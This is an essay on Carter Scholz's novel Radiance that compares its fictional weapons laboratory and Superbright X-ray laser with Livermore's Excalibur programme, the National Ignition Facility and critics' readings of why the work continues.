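# Carter Scholz's novel Radiance and the comparison between weapons scientists and AI researchers

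## What is Radiance about?

Carter Scholz's *Radiance* (2002) is a novel about physicists at a nuclear weapons laboratory in California in the early 1990s. Their best-known project is a missile-defence weapon that has received funding for years but has never worked. Scholz modelled the laboratory, which his characters call the Lab, on Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The book is a roman à clef, portraying real people and events under invented names. Scholz was known for science fiction, but L. Timmel Duchamp, in *Its awful and enticing radiance* (2002), thought "fiction about science" was a better label for this novel.

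Part of the story came out in 1995 as a novella in Greg Bear's anthology *New Legends*. Scholz reworked it into the opening section of the novel, which Picador published in February 2002. *Radiance* is the first novel Scholz wrote alone, though two reviews, Andrew O'Hehir's *"Radiance" by Carter Scholz* in Salon and Kirkus Reviews' *Radiance*, call it a first novel. He had already published *Palimpsests* (1984) with Glenn Harcourt. After *Radiance* went out of print, the essayist Gwern Branwen transcribed the hardcover from a scan and put it online, with footnotes on its many allusions, extracts from related works and a comparison with the novella.

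### The Lab and the weapon

A nuclear weapons laboratory designs warheads, tests them and checks the condition of those the military already has. Until 1992 American designers could test warheads by exploding them, usually underground in the Nevada desert. The federal government owned Livermore and paid for it through the Department of Energy, while the University of California ran it under contract. Scholz keeps this arrangement, and the plot depends on it, because the Lab's director has to please senators to get funding and the university's regents to keep his job. He has about ten thousand employees and a budget of around a billion dollars a year.

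In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and Scholz uses the passage as an epigraph. The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars. Its purpose was to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, possibly thousands at once and within about half an hour of launch.

One candidate for the job was the X-ray laser. A laser pumps energy into a material until enough of its atoms are excited. Light of the right wavelength then triggers those atoms to give off more light of the same wavelength in the same direction. An X-ray laser strong enough to wreck a missile needs an enormous amount of energy in a very short time, so the designers proposed to power it with a nuclear bomb. Livermore called its version Excalibur. The novel's version is Superbright, the centrepiece of a programme named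 Radiance. Superbright is an orbiting station of hair-thin rods arranged around a bomb. The explosion would charge the rods, which would fire their beams in the microsecond before it destroyed the station. The Lab's director promises that the beams will spread by no more than a metre over a thousand miles, and says that a single station would down every missile an enemy could launch.

### Part I: a beam that isn't there

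The story opens on 31 October 1991, weeks before the end of the Soviet Union. Philip Quine is 37. He made his name with an elegant experiment on single photons, and Aron Réti, the Lab's elderly founder, lured him to California with an offer of unlimited resources. With them, Quine built in a month a detector he had failed to build in two years at his university. After that the ideas stopped coming, and he drifted into working on other people's problems. Now he looks after the computer model of Superbright's rods, and he cannot make it agree with the test data.

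His boss is Leo Highet, a gifted talker who compares himself to Leonardo da Vinci and admits in private to being "a second rate physicist". Highet talks up fashionable subjects at conferences, including cold fusion, nanotechnology and neural nets. Artificial intelligence has only a minor place in the book, and this is mainly where it appears. Warren Slater, who ran the tests, has already resigned in protest over the claims for Superbright. The Lab classified his resignation letter, so nobody outside can read his reasons. Highet tells his staff that Slater was a menace "because he didn't care about winning".

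Highet plans a briefing for an upcoming congressional visit. The Lab will start with footage of successful tests, then show video simulations that point out some potential problems, because "by defining the problems we control the questions". It will end with solutions to those problems and new spin-off programmes. Bernd Dietz, who handles materials, asks if they can drop the last part, "the science fiction". Highet says no, because without closure people are left ready to ask questions. One of the new programmes is a swarm of small interceptor missiles, which Dietz recognises as a design the Lab shelved ten years earlier because it violated the treaty limiting missile defences. Every visitor will also take home a laser-etched disk with the Radiance logo.

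The same chapters show how a weak result leads to more funding. Quine says in a meeting that the Superbright tests have so far yielded a few bright spots in the readings and no numerical agreement with theory. Highet answers that he hears a need for more tests, and gives Quine nine days to add instruments to an 80-kiloton explosion already scheduled. He also assigns Quine a young researcher, Jef Thorpe, who begins changing the numbers in Quine's model. After hours of this, with the simulated rods turned to one particular angle, the blurred ring on the screen closes to a bright point. Thorpe is pleased and uneasy, and says the model is "tweaked to hell and gone".

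Quine stays up and finds the fault near dawn. In a test, beryllium reflectors bounce radiation from the rods to the sensors. The beryllium contains traces of oxygen, and when the bomb goes off, that oxygen glows at the wavelength theory predicts for the laser. Thorpe's adjustments had made the model favour this wavelength. So the sensors recorded a false signal, the model was adjusted to fit it, and the next readings would seem to confirm the model. Quine notices what looks like the same adjustment, half erased, on the whiteboard of Devon Null, the absent theorist who originated Superbright. He cannot tell whether the adjustment began as error or fraud.

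To check, he has Dietz build a second set of reflectors out of hydrogen and wire them separately. On the evening of the test, Highet gathers a senator and other guests at a ranch a hundred miles from the site. Thorpe puts the beryllium readings on a screen, and the centre turns red. He reports a beam a hundred times brighter than in the last test, possibly a thousand. Highet takes the larger number and promises to neutralise every enemy missile on Earth "in a few years". The hydrogen reflectors show no beam. When Quine tells him this, Highet concludes that they need another test. Each test costs about fifty million dollars, and he has already asked Réti to help him get another three hundred million over the next year.

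Every outcome, then, becomes an argument for spending. The bright spots were used to justify a test, the adjusted model would have been too, and now so is the proof that the bright spots were an illusion. Quine has known from the start that someone tweaks a simulation until it approximates success, with "the success conjured as proof for more funding". Highet calls this "tweak and squeak".

Quine is partly to blame. After he had found the flaw in the simulation, he praised it to Highet, proposed that Thorpe present it, and told him nothing about the second reflectors. Thorpe is easy to blame because he had worked with a discredited cold-fusion team, and the Lab eventually fires him, while Quine gets a promotion. In his review *Radiance*, Rick Kleffel (2003) describes Quine as the man who stands up for the truth. That description fits the critical report Quine later writes better than it fits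 his treatment of Thorpe.

The briefing never happens. Senator Chase, the programme's main opponent in Congress, turns up early with two government auditors and asks for a yes or no on whether Superbright will work. "Beyond question," says Highet. He then mentions new results he can't discuss in open session, and calls the senator an asshole and perhaps a traitor. A bomb threat empties the building. In the confusion Quine loses his identity badge, and guards push him out through the gate among the protesters, where he kneels in tear gas repeating that he belongs inside.

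### Part II: Highet goes

The second part, "Dual Use", is set in the spring of 1992 and told from Highet's point of view. "Dual use" means technology with both military and civilian applications, and with the Cold War over, Washington wants the laboratories to produce more of it. Highet tells his section leaders to find civilian labels for the weapons work they already do. A consultant named Dan Root and a mobile-phone entrepreneur named Orrin Gate say they want to use the small interceptors, now called Slingshot, as communications satellites. Highet comes to suspect that Gate has Korean buyers in mind, who would use them for some other purpose.

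Quine hands in his report. It finds that the hydrogen reflectors recorded only a spike in the background noise, a million times weaker than the brightness the Lab had claimed. Highet puts him on leave the same day and sweeps the report into a drawer, but a copy reaches Chase.

The novel then follows Highet through a bad weekend. He drives to his dying mother's house in the desert, stays one night, quarrels with his brother and walks out before breakfast is over. At a political fundraiser he courts a man he mistakes for a university regent, but the man wants a patent on multiplication. On Sunday a review committee tells him to resign, and he learns that his replacement will be Quine, whose report impressed the committee with its candour. He spends the night drunk in a rented storage unit, sorting the records of the companies through which he and Root sold Lab technology, "the damaging from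 the damning". On Monday morning he gives the harmless ones to Jeremy Rector, a federal auditor, and hints at a well-paid job. Rector takes the job, and when Part III begins he is the Lab's principal management analyst and the auditors' report has cleared the Radiance team.

### Part III: Quine takes over

"Stewardship" begins in January 1994. Quine is 40 and director of the Lab, which he wants to run honestly. He is also in a relationship he would rather keep quiet, with Lynn Hamlin, an anti-nuclear activist he met in Part I when he gave her a lift from a protest. Washington has just cancelled a series of fifteen nuclear tests, and the Lab's new duty is "stockpile stewardship", which means keeping the existing warheads reliable without exploding any. Officially there will be no new designs except in the supreme national interest, but Frank Szabo, who misses Highet and lets Quine know it,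 says such a statement "is operative until it's not".

Giving up tests leaves the weapons designers with little to do, and Szabo asks who would come to work as a nuclear janitor. The group's answer is Avalon, planned as the most powerful laser in the world, which would crush pellets of fuel until their atoms fuse. It would attract young physicists and supply data for weapons science. Larger computers would simulate the explosions that the Lab can no longer set off, although someone recalls that they got into trouble with Superbright by trusting simulations. They list the costs on a whiteboard, and the ones Scholz gives add up to more than $2.6 billion, including $1.1 billion for Avalon.

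The Lab's history with laser fusion might have discouraged Quine. In 1974 Highet and Réti published a calculation that a thousand joules of laser energy would be enough for fusion to break even. The Lab built the laser, and the experiment failed. The physicists raised their estimate of the energy required, then raised it again, and each time asked for a bigger machine.

Réti comes to see Quine, the new director, and demands that he save Radiance by repurposing it against asteroids. "We must find the next enemy," he says. Quine refuses to have anything more to do with the programme, "in name or in fact". But a few minutes earlier, he had tried to soothe the old man by suggesting that he could see Avalon as a way to continue and vindicate the X-ray laser work. Quine has also asked his staff to say "dual benefit" instead of "dual use".

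The reforms end in much the same way. Quine gets caught up in Avalon and makes the kind of compromise he had held against Highet, and test data leak from the Lab. In the last ten pages, Scholz includes voices from *American Ground Zero*, Carole Gallagher's book of testimony from people who lived with the fallout of the Nevada tests. The novel ends with Quine whispering "Stop" as the traffic rushes on.

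### What the style leaves out

*Radiance* is harder to read than a summary of it suggests. Scholz marks the start of a speech with a dash but doesn't mark the end, and he often doesn't say who is talking. Characters cut each other off mid-word. Radio chatter, road signs and the labels on boxes also interrupt sentences. Quine, for example, hears "affic and weather togeth" on his car radio before he turns it off. During the party at the ranch, a line of advice comes up three times amid the babble: translate the project into terms attractive to DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), then to the Department of Energy, then to Disney. Scholz says in his acknowledgements that he copied some of the official prose word for word from public documents of the Defense and Energy departments and their laboratories.

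The narration also stays close to two men, Quine in the first and third parts and Highet in the second. Neither of them knows enough, so the reader learns about as much as a Lab employee without the right clearance would. A cartoon on Quine's office wall reads "Curiosity Is Not A Need To Know". For months he shares that office with the belongings of Devon Null, who begins to look like a name attached to Highet's business ventures only in Part II, when the narration follows Highet. (On Unix computers, /dev/null is the file that discards whatever a program writes to it.) We learn of Slater's objections mostly through the man who suppressed them. The leak that ends Highet's career also happens out of sight. Lynn has a copy of the Superbright report before Quine submits it, and when he asks over dinner who gave it to her, she says she can't tell him.

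## How much of the novel happened at Livermore?

The overselling and the false signal both happened, but about six years earlier than in the novel. Livermore exploded bombs under the Nevada desert to power X-ray lasers, and the same reflector fault as in the novel misled its physicists. Scholz's larger inventions are about what happened to the people afterwards.

### From a lecture to the Oval Office

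The idea for Excalibur came from George Chapline, a Livermore physicist who combined something he had heard in a Soviet colleague's lecture with the results of an American nuclear test. Hecht, in *The History of the X-ray Laser*, dates the first attempt to 13 September 1978, when an equipment failure left Chapline with no measurements. Meanwhile, his younger colleague Peter Hagelstein was searching for a design by computer, and went through 45 schemes before he found one that might work. On 14 November 1980 the laboratory tried both men's designs in a single explosion, named Dauphin. Both seemed to succeed, and Hagelstein's gave the more intense beam.

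Edward Teller, a principal designer of the hydrogen bomb and a founder of Livermore, and his protégé Lowell Wood thought this could stop a Soviet missile attack. Early in 1981 they began lobbying the new Reagan administration. That February the magazine *Aviation Week* printed a leaked account in which one bomb drove about fifty rods, each aimed at a different missile. Among the obvious doubts Hecht lists are that moving the rods might set them vibrating, and that the conventional explosives that start a nuclear bomb might shake them off target. Physicists at the Soviet weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 wrote in 1997 that they had set out to learn whether a laser like the one in *Aviation Week* was possible, and that they tested X-ray lasers with nuclear explosions in 1987.

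Livermore's own forecast was cautious. In 1982 a White House panel asked the laboratory to review its progress, and Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design, led the reply. His group estimated that it would take six years at $150–200 million a year just to find out if the weapon was feasible, and that nobody could have one ready before the mid-1990s. In September Teller told Reagan it would take five years. Historians disagree about how much that conversation mattered. William Broad, a *New York Times* reporter who wrote two books on the subject, held that Teller had misled the government into Star Wars. Ray Pollock, who was in the room, thought Teller had mostly confused the president.

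### A glow in the reflectors

Three days after Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, Livermore tested the laser again, but the sensors failed. A repeat test on 16 December, called Romano, appeared to show a working laser.

Livermore measured the beam by its reflection from beryllium, as the Lab does in the novel. Soon after the Romano test, George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, warned in a memo that the heated reflectors could give off a signal of their own. Nobody had measured that signal separately, so the scientists didn't know how much to subtract. Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, used different instruments in one of its own Nevada nuclear tests in August 1984 and found little or no laser light.

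Livermore's next big test, on 23 March 1985, led to talk of a beam a million times brighter. Los Alamos physicists reviewed the results, ran the missing calibration in a test of their own, and traced the false signal to oxygen in the reflectors. They wanted Livermore to design a new sensor before testing again. Livermore refused because the work would take six months and the delay would look bad politically. It did change the reflectors, using hydrogen gas in a test called Goldstone on 28 December 1985. The beam was at most a tenth of what theory required.

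Scholz follows this closely, including the hydrogen, but he makes the result much worse, since Quine's report leaves no beam at all. The real evidence is less clear. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, investigated press reports of a "design flaw" in the instruments. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) concluded that there was none, though it accepted that past power readings had been inaccurate. When the auditors interviewed the critics named in the press, none disputed that the laser had worked to some degree. According to other accounts, a 1985 review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found no conclusive evidence of a laser in any test. Hecht thinks the bomb programme has a reasonable claim to the first X-ray laser, and adds that the results may never be published openly.

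The same audit shows how the Department of Energy justified faster spending while the programme's main measurement was in doubt. The department argued that a Soviet X-ray laser could threaten American defences in space, and that the only way to judge the threat was to do the research. Teller had told a meeting in September 1985 that Reagan wanted another $100 million for Excalibur. GAO found $38 million of Pentagon money going to the weapons laboratories that fiscal year, $20 million of it to Livermore's X-ray laser. It also found a proposal to transfer $62 million more, which would bring the total to $100 million.

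### Two adjectives

Six days after the Romano test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser. He said three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction that changed the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement" and said the laser was not ready. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that Woodruff not send it, reasoning that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller was an optimist.

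GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) explains that "quantitative" meant results came close to the computer model, which implied that the scientists broadly understood the physics. "Qualitative" meant the results were further off. The auditors could find no agreed number that separated the two. Scholz's physicists quarrel over the same words when Highet plans his briefing. One objects that the data may or may not show qualitative agreement, "but never quantitative".

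A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, about a more powerful version called Super-Excalibur. He said a single module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force. Highet's claim for one Superbright station is hardly stronger than Teller's. According to GAO, nobody had yet tested the concept in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff drafted another letter, calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely", and Batzel stopped that one too. Batzel told the auditors that he did not dispute the physics, but objected to discussing budgets with an official outside the normal funding channel. Woodruff made his case to Nitze in person for about two hours, but left nothing in writing.

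Woodruff resigned as head of the weapons programme in October 1985. The laboratory moved him to a windowless room, which he called Gorky West after the city where the Soviet government confined dissidents. He filed a grievance in April 1987, and it reached the press that October. The Los Angeles Times (1987) quoted his complaint that Teller and Wood had given "overly optimistic, technically incorrect statements" to the nation's top policymakers.

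The auditors' comparison of documents complicates Broad's story of a truthful manager silenced by his superiors. In January 1984, weeks after he drafted his first correction, Woodruff sent Keyworth and others a memo saying that two of Teller's three factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". Shortly after Teller's 1984 letters, Woodruff and the programme's other managers began to mention Super-Excalibur in their presentations. GAO concluded that Livermore's official statements had resembled most of those Woodruff objected to, and that the laboratory's scientists disagreed about which were accurate.

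That finding supports Teller less than it may seem to. The auditors compared his statements with the laboratory's official ones and did not try to establish whether anyone's were correct, so his could have matched even if the whole laboratory was too optimistic. Woodruff also stayed firm on the point that mattered most for a weapon. He wrote in a 1984 memo that the laser's feasibility was still unknown, and George Miller, his successor, told the auditors that it had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still wasn't in 1988. Representative Pete Stark called the report inaccurate and biased and asked for a retraction, but The Scientist (1989) reported that GAO stood by it.

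### The end of Excalibur

A test in September 1986 suggested that Livermore had learned to focus the beam, but another in April 1987 showed that it had not. The Department of Energy kept the programme's budget secret, but published accounts put the peak at $349 million, in 1987. Work on a weapon ended with the budget of March 1988. The programme had carried out ten tests by 1992, when the United States stopped nuclear testing and the last planned test was cancelled.

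By then Teller and Wood were promoting Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small interceptors that would destroy missiles by colliding with them. Teller had called a similar scheme outlandish in the early 1980s. The first price was $10 billion for about 100,000 interceptors. By 1989 it was $55 billion for 4,600. The project lasted until 1993. The interceptors that Highet adds to his briefing seem to be based on Brilliant Pebbles.

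The novel therefore opens more than three years after the real weapon project had ended. Moving the scandal to 1991 lets Scholz have the weapon fail just as the Soviet Union collapses. He also gives his characters different fates from those of their real counterparts. Highet loses his job because of the exposure, while Batzel retired. Quine becomes director because of his critical report, whereas Woodruff had little to do for two years because of his objections. A new director then put Woodruff in charge of work on treaty verification, and he left for Los Alamos in 1990. Miller, who had taken over Woodruff's post, became Livermore's director in 2006. The auditor whom Highet wins over with a job has no known real-life counterpart.

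Stephen Cass, who reviewed the novel for IEEE Spectrum in September 2002, wrote that it is fiction that borrows from published accounts, not an accurate portrayal of Livermore. He called Réti, the Lab's founder, an obvious caricature of Teller, complete with the walking stick and the habit of writing to the president as a private citizen on Lab letterhead. Most of the other matches between the novel and Livermore are based only on resemblance.

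| In the novel | At Livermore | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| The Lab | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Documented: IEEE Spectrum calls it "thinly veiled" |
| Aron Réti | Edward Teller | Documented: IEEE Spectrum names him |
| Superbright | Excalibur and Super-Excalibur | Documented for the design; conjecture for the name |
| The beryllium reflectors and the hydrogen check | The tests of 1985 | Documented: the same fault and the same remedy |
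| Warren Slater | Roy Woodruff | Conjecture: both resign over exaggerated claims |
| Leo Highet | Lowell Wood, with some of Roger Batzel | Conjecture: Wood was a salesman for new weapons, but never director |
| Philip Quine | Peter Hagelstein and George Maenchen | Conjecture: one wrote the computer model, the other saw the flaw |
| Slingshot | Brilliant Pebbles | Conjecture, but close |
| Avalon | The National Ignition Facility | Conjecture, but close |

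Armand Steradian, a minor character, may be based on two people. He is a visiting journalist who studies the beliefs of people who build weapons of mass destruction, and he has published a book on scientific fraud. His research fits the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, and his book fits Broad, who wrote *Betrayers of the Truth* (1982) with Nicholas Wade. When a television interviewer asks Réti about faked results, Réti lists great scientists who tidied their data, among them Ptolemy, Newton, Mendel and Millikan. Broad and Wade discuss all four in their book.

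Gwern's edition also draws on "Old Legends", a memoir by the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford. Benford worked at Livermore in the late 1960s and later belonged to a group of writers and engineers who campaigned for missile defence. "Old Legends" appeared in 1995 in the same anthology as Scholz's novella, and describes how physicists and science fiction writers borrowed from each other. Excalibur is an example, since Hagelstein's doctoral thesis on X-ray lasers mentioned weapons from science fiction among the possible uses.

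### Avalon and the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a laser the size of a football stadium that crushes pellets of fusion fuel. Livermore planned it in the 1990s, partly to study weapons physics without exploding weapons. The laboratory defines ignition as a pellet releasing more energy than the laser delivered to the target. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) says it began pursuing that goal in the 1960s.

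For years NIF looked a lot like Avalon. Laser Focus World's *Government officials still arguing over National Ignition Facility price tag* reported an official estimate of $3.3 billion and a completion date of 2008, six years late. Officials had also knowingly played down the technical problems and altered an outside contractor's evaluation, according to a summary of GAO's findings by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The day before the deadline for ignition, *So Far Unfruitful, Fusion Project Faces a Frugal Congress* (Broad, 2012) put the spending at more than $5 billion and reported that the machine had not worked. NIF missed the deadline, and its managers gave more of its time to weapons research. Riccardo Betti, a fusion physicist at the University of Rochester, warned in Scientific American that the ignition effort might become "subcritical".

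On 5 December 2022 the laser met the goal that Livermore had set and repeatedly missed. It delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, and the fuel released 3.15. In April 2025 a shot released 8.6 megajoules, about four times what the laser had put in. This is still a long way from a power station, because the laser draws roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. Scholz had finished his book two decades before the 2022 result, and a reader in 2012 could reasonably have thought he had been right about the laser. But the missed deadlines and misleading reports to Congress were poor evidence about whether the physics would work.

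Livermore had a second X-ray laser project in the 1980s, which the novel leaves out. It used the laboratory's fusion lasers in place of bombs, and this made experiments easier to repeat because, as Hecht notes, the lasers could fire several times a day and the equipment survived. On 13 July 1984 a selenium target gave off a bright X-ray signal, but the spectrometer couldn't identify its wavelength. The team had expected 18.3 nanometres. A new spectrometer showed 20.6 and 20.9, so the team's theory had predicted the wrong line. The group presented its results at an open conference three months later. The Excalibur physicists had to wait months for another explosion, and colleagues without clearance could not check their findings.

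### What Gusterson found

Hugh Gusterson had campaigned against nuclear weapons in San Francisco before he studied the people who designed them. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* traces the change to a high school debate, where he was impressed by a Livermore scientist's belief that the work was honourable. Gusterson moved to Livermore in 1987 and stayed two and a half years. Anthropologists like to follow people around, but he had no clearance, and in a talk published by The Singju Post he recalls that the cafeteria was the only part of the laboratory he could enter. So he relied heavily on interviews. He began with the one person he knew, whose father, a weapons scientist, spent three hours telling Gusterson his life story.

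The scientists Gusterson describes in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) are more varied than Scholz's. MIT News reports that three-quarters were active Christians and that a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Many justified their work by deterrence. They thought the bombs were better than napalm because they would prevent war and so never be used. In the novel, Quine offers no such justification when Lynn asks whether he believes in Radiance. He replies, "It's what I do."

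The Livermore scientists did share Quine's absorption in technical problems. One called the laboratory "the ultimate toy shop", according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), and most mentioned only in passing what their weapons would do to people. Nuclear tests served as initiations, and a successful one strengthened a designer's ties to the group and the shared belief that people who know what they are doing can control such weapons. The magazine's reviewer, who opposed the laboratory's work, thought Gusterson was too reluctant to say whether the scientists were right.

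Gusterson's essay "A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns" (2005) follows the profession through three generations. The physicists of the Manhattan Project and the early Cold War had broad training and invented the weapons. Their successors learned as apprentices, through repeated tests, and spent their careers on smaller and smaller improvements. Designers who arrived after testing stopped in 1992 learn from simulations and machines like NIF, and may never see one of their designs explode. Gusterson calls this "involution", the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term for a practice that becomes more elaborate while yielding less. As early as 1996, he told MIT News that the older scientists still believed in explosions, while younger ones thought computers and lasers could replace some of the explosions. He writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that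 managers later told him confidence in the warheads ultimately depends on the designers' judgement.

Careerism is a poor description of most of these people, if it means putting their own advancement ahead of the purpose or truth of the work. Secrecy kept them from showing outside employers much of what they had done, and Gusterson said they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defence, though they got good funding and freedom from grant applications in return. A passage from *Nuclear Rites* reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, which monitors the weapons laboratories, quotes Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement. He thought most employees had needed work and taken a well-paid job. Taking a job for that reason doesn't make people exaggerate test results.

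The charge better fits the senior people who dealt with Washington, though it doesn't explain everything they did. Hecht wondered whether Teller and Wood misunderstood the engineering, wanted glory, were too attached to the idea to see its faults, or hoped to frighten the Soviets, and he suspected some of each. Gusterson's interviews can't settle the question because he was never present when managers decided what to tell Congress.

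## Why can nobody in the novel stop the work?

Highet and Quine run the Lab in opposite ways, but the weapons work continues under both. People who have written about the novel give three explanations, which they often mix. One is that the people in charge put their own advancement first. Another is that the organisation keeps those who are willing to carry on and loses everyone else, so a new director soon acts much like the old one. The third is that technology advances whoever is in charge, and that if the Lab closed, somebody else would build the same things. The distinction matters because each explanation leads to different expectations of an honest director, like the one in Part III.

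### Organisms above the individual

Gwern, in *Book Reviews*, recalls discovering the novel through a passage Duchamp had quoted. In it, Quine lies beside Lynn at night while a voice in him traces the work back to before Hanford, the Washington State plant that made plutonium for the first bombs. The voice lists Wilhelm Röntgen X-raying his wife's hand, the factory women who licked their brushes while painting glowing watch dials and later died, and Ernest Lawrence running across the Berkeley campus shouting that he was going to be famous. It ends with the first rock anyone threw. Lawrence's ambition is one part of a history much longer than anyone's career. The Lab's scientists are "mere gatekeepers of that power", or perhaps its prisoners.

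Gwern sees the book as a struggle among organisms that exist above the level of individuals. In his reading, the Lab has its own culture, loyalties and goals, and depends on government money. He describes the protesters in much the same way, since they also need funding, coax information out of Lab employees and press people like Lynn to serve the cause. The Pentagon quietly encourages research into better nuclear weapons, and there are hints of foreign governments such as North Korea in the background. He places the Technium above all of them. The term comes from the writer Kevin Kelly and refers to science and technology as a single entity, with "its own drives and selection effects", that favours the spread of technology of every kind.

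Réti's maxim that funding comes from the enemy, which Gwern cites, applies to both laboratories and protest groups. A laboratory that stops winning money shrinks, and a protest group without an enemy loses its donors. Over time, the groups that remain are the ones whose members kept finding reasons to go on, so the comparison doesn't require an organisation to have a mind.

That puts the protesters on the same level as the weapons designers. But Duchamp, in the earlier *Its awful and enticing radiance*, considers Lynn one of the few emotionally and morally grown-up people in the book. We see Lynn only through Highet and Quine, who each call her a Luddite, and Quine takes her opposition so lightly that he offers her a job at the Lab. Neither man takes in a clear moral argument against the weapons, so the novel never states one, and Duchamp thinks Scholz leaves the reader to supply it. If she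 is right, the protesters look like one more interest group partly because the men we follow aren't listening to them. Gwern's view has some evidence too, since somebody passes Lynn a Lab document and she protects the source.

### Satire or tragedy

Gwern calls *Radiance* a tragedy because of the gap between what we hoped Quine might do and what happens. The publisher's summary calls it a "vivid satire", but Gwern thinks only a reader who didn't know how closely it follows real events could say that, and that anyone who expects more satire in Part III has missed the point. He compares it to *Dune Messiah*, the sequel in which Frank Herbert took apart the heroic story he had told in *Dune*. When Highet falls, Quine looks like the honest man who has brought down a fraud. Then he gives way to his surroundings, his sense of duty and "his own belief in the desirability of progress". Gwern puts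 the word "corrupted" in quotation marks, and many readers would admire Quine's sense of duty and belief in progress.

Scholz makes the two directors alike even in their bodies. Gwern notices that both limp at some point, as Teller did, and that both have red, inflamed faces. Duchamp notes that both also have diarrhoea, pass the same road signs on the drive to work, and have ants on their leftover pizza at home.

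Quine secures the future of Avalon, which Gwern takes to be the National Ignition Facility, and then learns that nuclear test data have leaked. Gwern reads the leak as the Technium at work. He writes that technology may be amoral but has "imperatives of its own", which favour openness and proliferation. Quine seems to believe something similar in the closing scene, where he sees endless further devices and feels that it makes no difference who invents them.

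### What Highet gets right

Even so, Gwern calls Highet "not wrong—just one-sided", because progress can stop. Athens and Florence declined, and people have lost knowledge they once had, as with scurvy. He thinks many Americans who saw Germany and Japan in ruins after the Second World War learned that such a collapse could happen anywhere. If progress can stop, a man who keeps a great laboratory supplied with money and talent is doing something valuable, even if he does it badly.

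But the same passage contains a good argument against Highet. Gwern describes science as a spirit of honesty and inquiry, and says people can keep imitating its procedures after losing that spirit. As an example, he writes that Japanese and Chinese researchers have run hundreds of experiments on acupuncture that seem to meet every known standard and always find that it works, while results elsewhere are far less favourable. The Superbright programme also had tests and review meetings, but its physicists still fitted their model to a false signal. If civilisations lose science by losing honest inquiry, Highet was contributing to that loss.

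Characters in the novel keep saying that the work goes on. Gwern connects this with the alchemists' great work, the search for a philosopher's stone that would turn base metals into gold, purify the soul and give eternal life. Alchemists were notorious for tricking princes into paying for their research. Yet Newton was an alchemist, Robert Boyle built modern chemistry partly on what alchemists had painfully learned, and Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder. Highet would like to be counted among such figures. In Salon, O'Hehir quotes him describing the release of the atom's power as opening "a crack through which light blazes". O'Hehir also says that Highet takes up more of the reader's imagination than Quine does.

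Gwern ends with a joke that Francis Bacon is the only crackpot in history who promised humanity so much and turned out to be completely right. But if Bacon was the only one, a senator listening to the next man with a Great Idea should expect to lose the money. Gunpowder and chemistry are also unplanned benefits, like the spin-offs Highet advertises, and arguing from such benefits would justify paying for almost anything. The history of alchemy better supports Gwern's refusal to sort scientists into honest ones and frauds, since Newton, whom Réti names among the great men who tidied their data, would belong in both groups.

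The review is much more ambivalent than an attack on careerists would be. It discusses science in general and doesn't mention AI.

### Politics, bureaucracy and a hostile author

Duchamp puts more of the blame on politics. She thinks the novel shows that having decent people at the top is not enough to keep us safe. She contrasts it with familiar images of nuclear control, such as the briefcase that follows the president and the hotline to Moscow, which suggest that it is. The novel's protagonist, in her view, is the Lab, which either destroys the integrity of the young men who come to do great science or throws them out as failures. Two directors of opposite temperament make little difference to it. Under Highet, 40 per cent of the annual budget has "disappeared", and his political and business allies use the Lab to fund their shell companies.

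Her conclusion is conditional, though. She writes that nobody responsible can be in control to the extent that scientific institutions exist to make profits and serve private interests in a "thoroughly corrupt political system". Less corrupt politics might therefore change the answer, but would not be enough if the Technium were the cause.

Stephen Cass, reviewing the book for IEEE Spectrum, gave an explanation of the same events that relies less on corruption. In his account, the Lab draws able and dedicated people into keeping it alive, and they continue failed or unfashionable projects under new labels. A director as busy as Quine may sign a report of some twenty volumes without reading every word, so something bad can slip through without anyone bribing him.

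O'Hehir raises a problem for all of these readings because Scholz may have decided the answer in advance. He says Scholz scourges both directors like the God of the Old Testament. They claim to have mastered the secrets of the nucleus but can't work a CD player or unclog a sink. When a right-wing radio host warns that America had better be ready to take on Korea, Iran and Iraq, Scholz doesn't consider that a reader might agree. This matters because the simplest explanation for continued weapons work is that plenty of people want the weapons. Many of the real designers Gusterson met believed in deterrence. If the novel's main advocate for the weapons is a buffoon on the radio, the work will seem to go on for no good reason.

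Bormgans, a blogger who reviewed the novel in 2020, thought instead that it avoids easy judgements and shows how hard democratic oversight is to get right. That seems true of the office politics, where most people have an understandable reason for what they do, but O'Hehir has the better case on the weapons themselves.

### An honest director takes over

Careerism among the Lab's leaders can't be the whole trouble, because replacing Highet with the more conscientious Quine ends only some of the fraud and the projects that depended on it. Quine's report discredits Superbright, he refuses to turn Radiance against asteroids, and he shows little of Highet's desire for applause. But Avalon goes ahead despite the Lab's record with laser fusion. One could reply that Quine was a careerist all along, since he kept quiet and let Thorpe take the blame. By that standard, though, many people who have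 kept quiet to protect a job are careerists, and the word no longer explains why this laboratory went wrong.

If the organisation selects people who will continue the work, honest directors should be rare, and one who does get the job should either give in or leave. The novel fits this quite well. Réti even describes how the selection began. He says the very best physicists of the wartime bomb project "did not want to go on making bombs", so he became the Lab's director "by a forfeit". Slater and Quine both object to the claims for Superbright, but Quine stays, while Slater resigns and then has no say.

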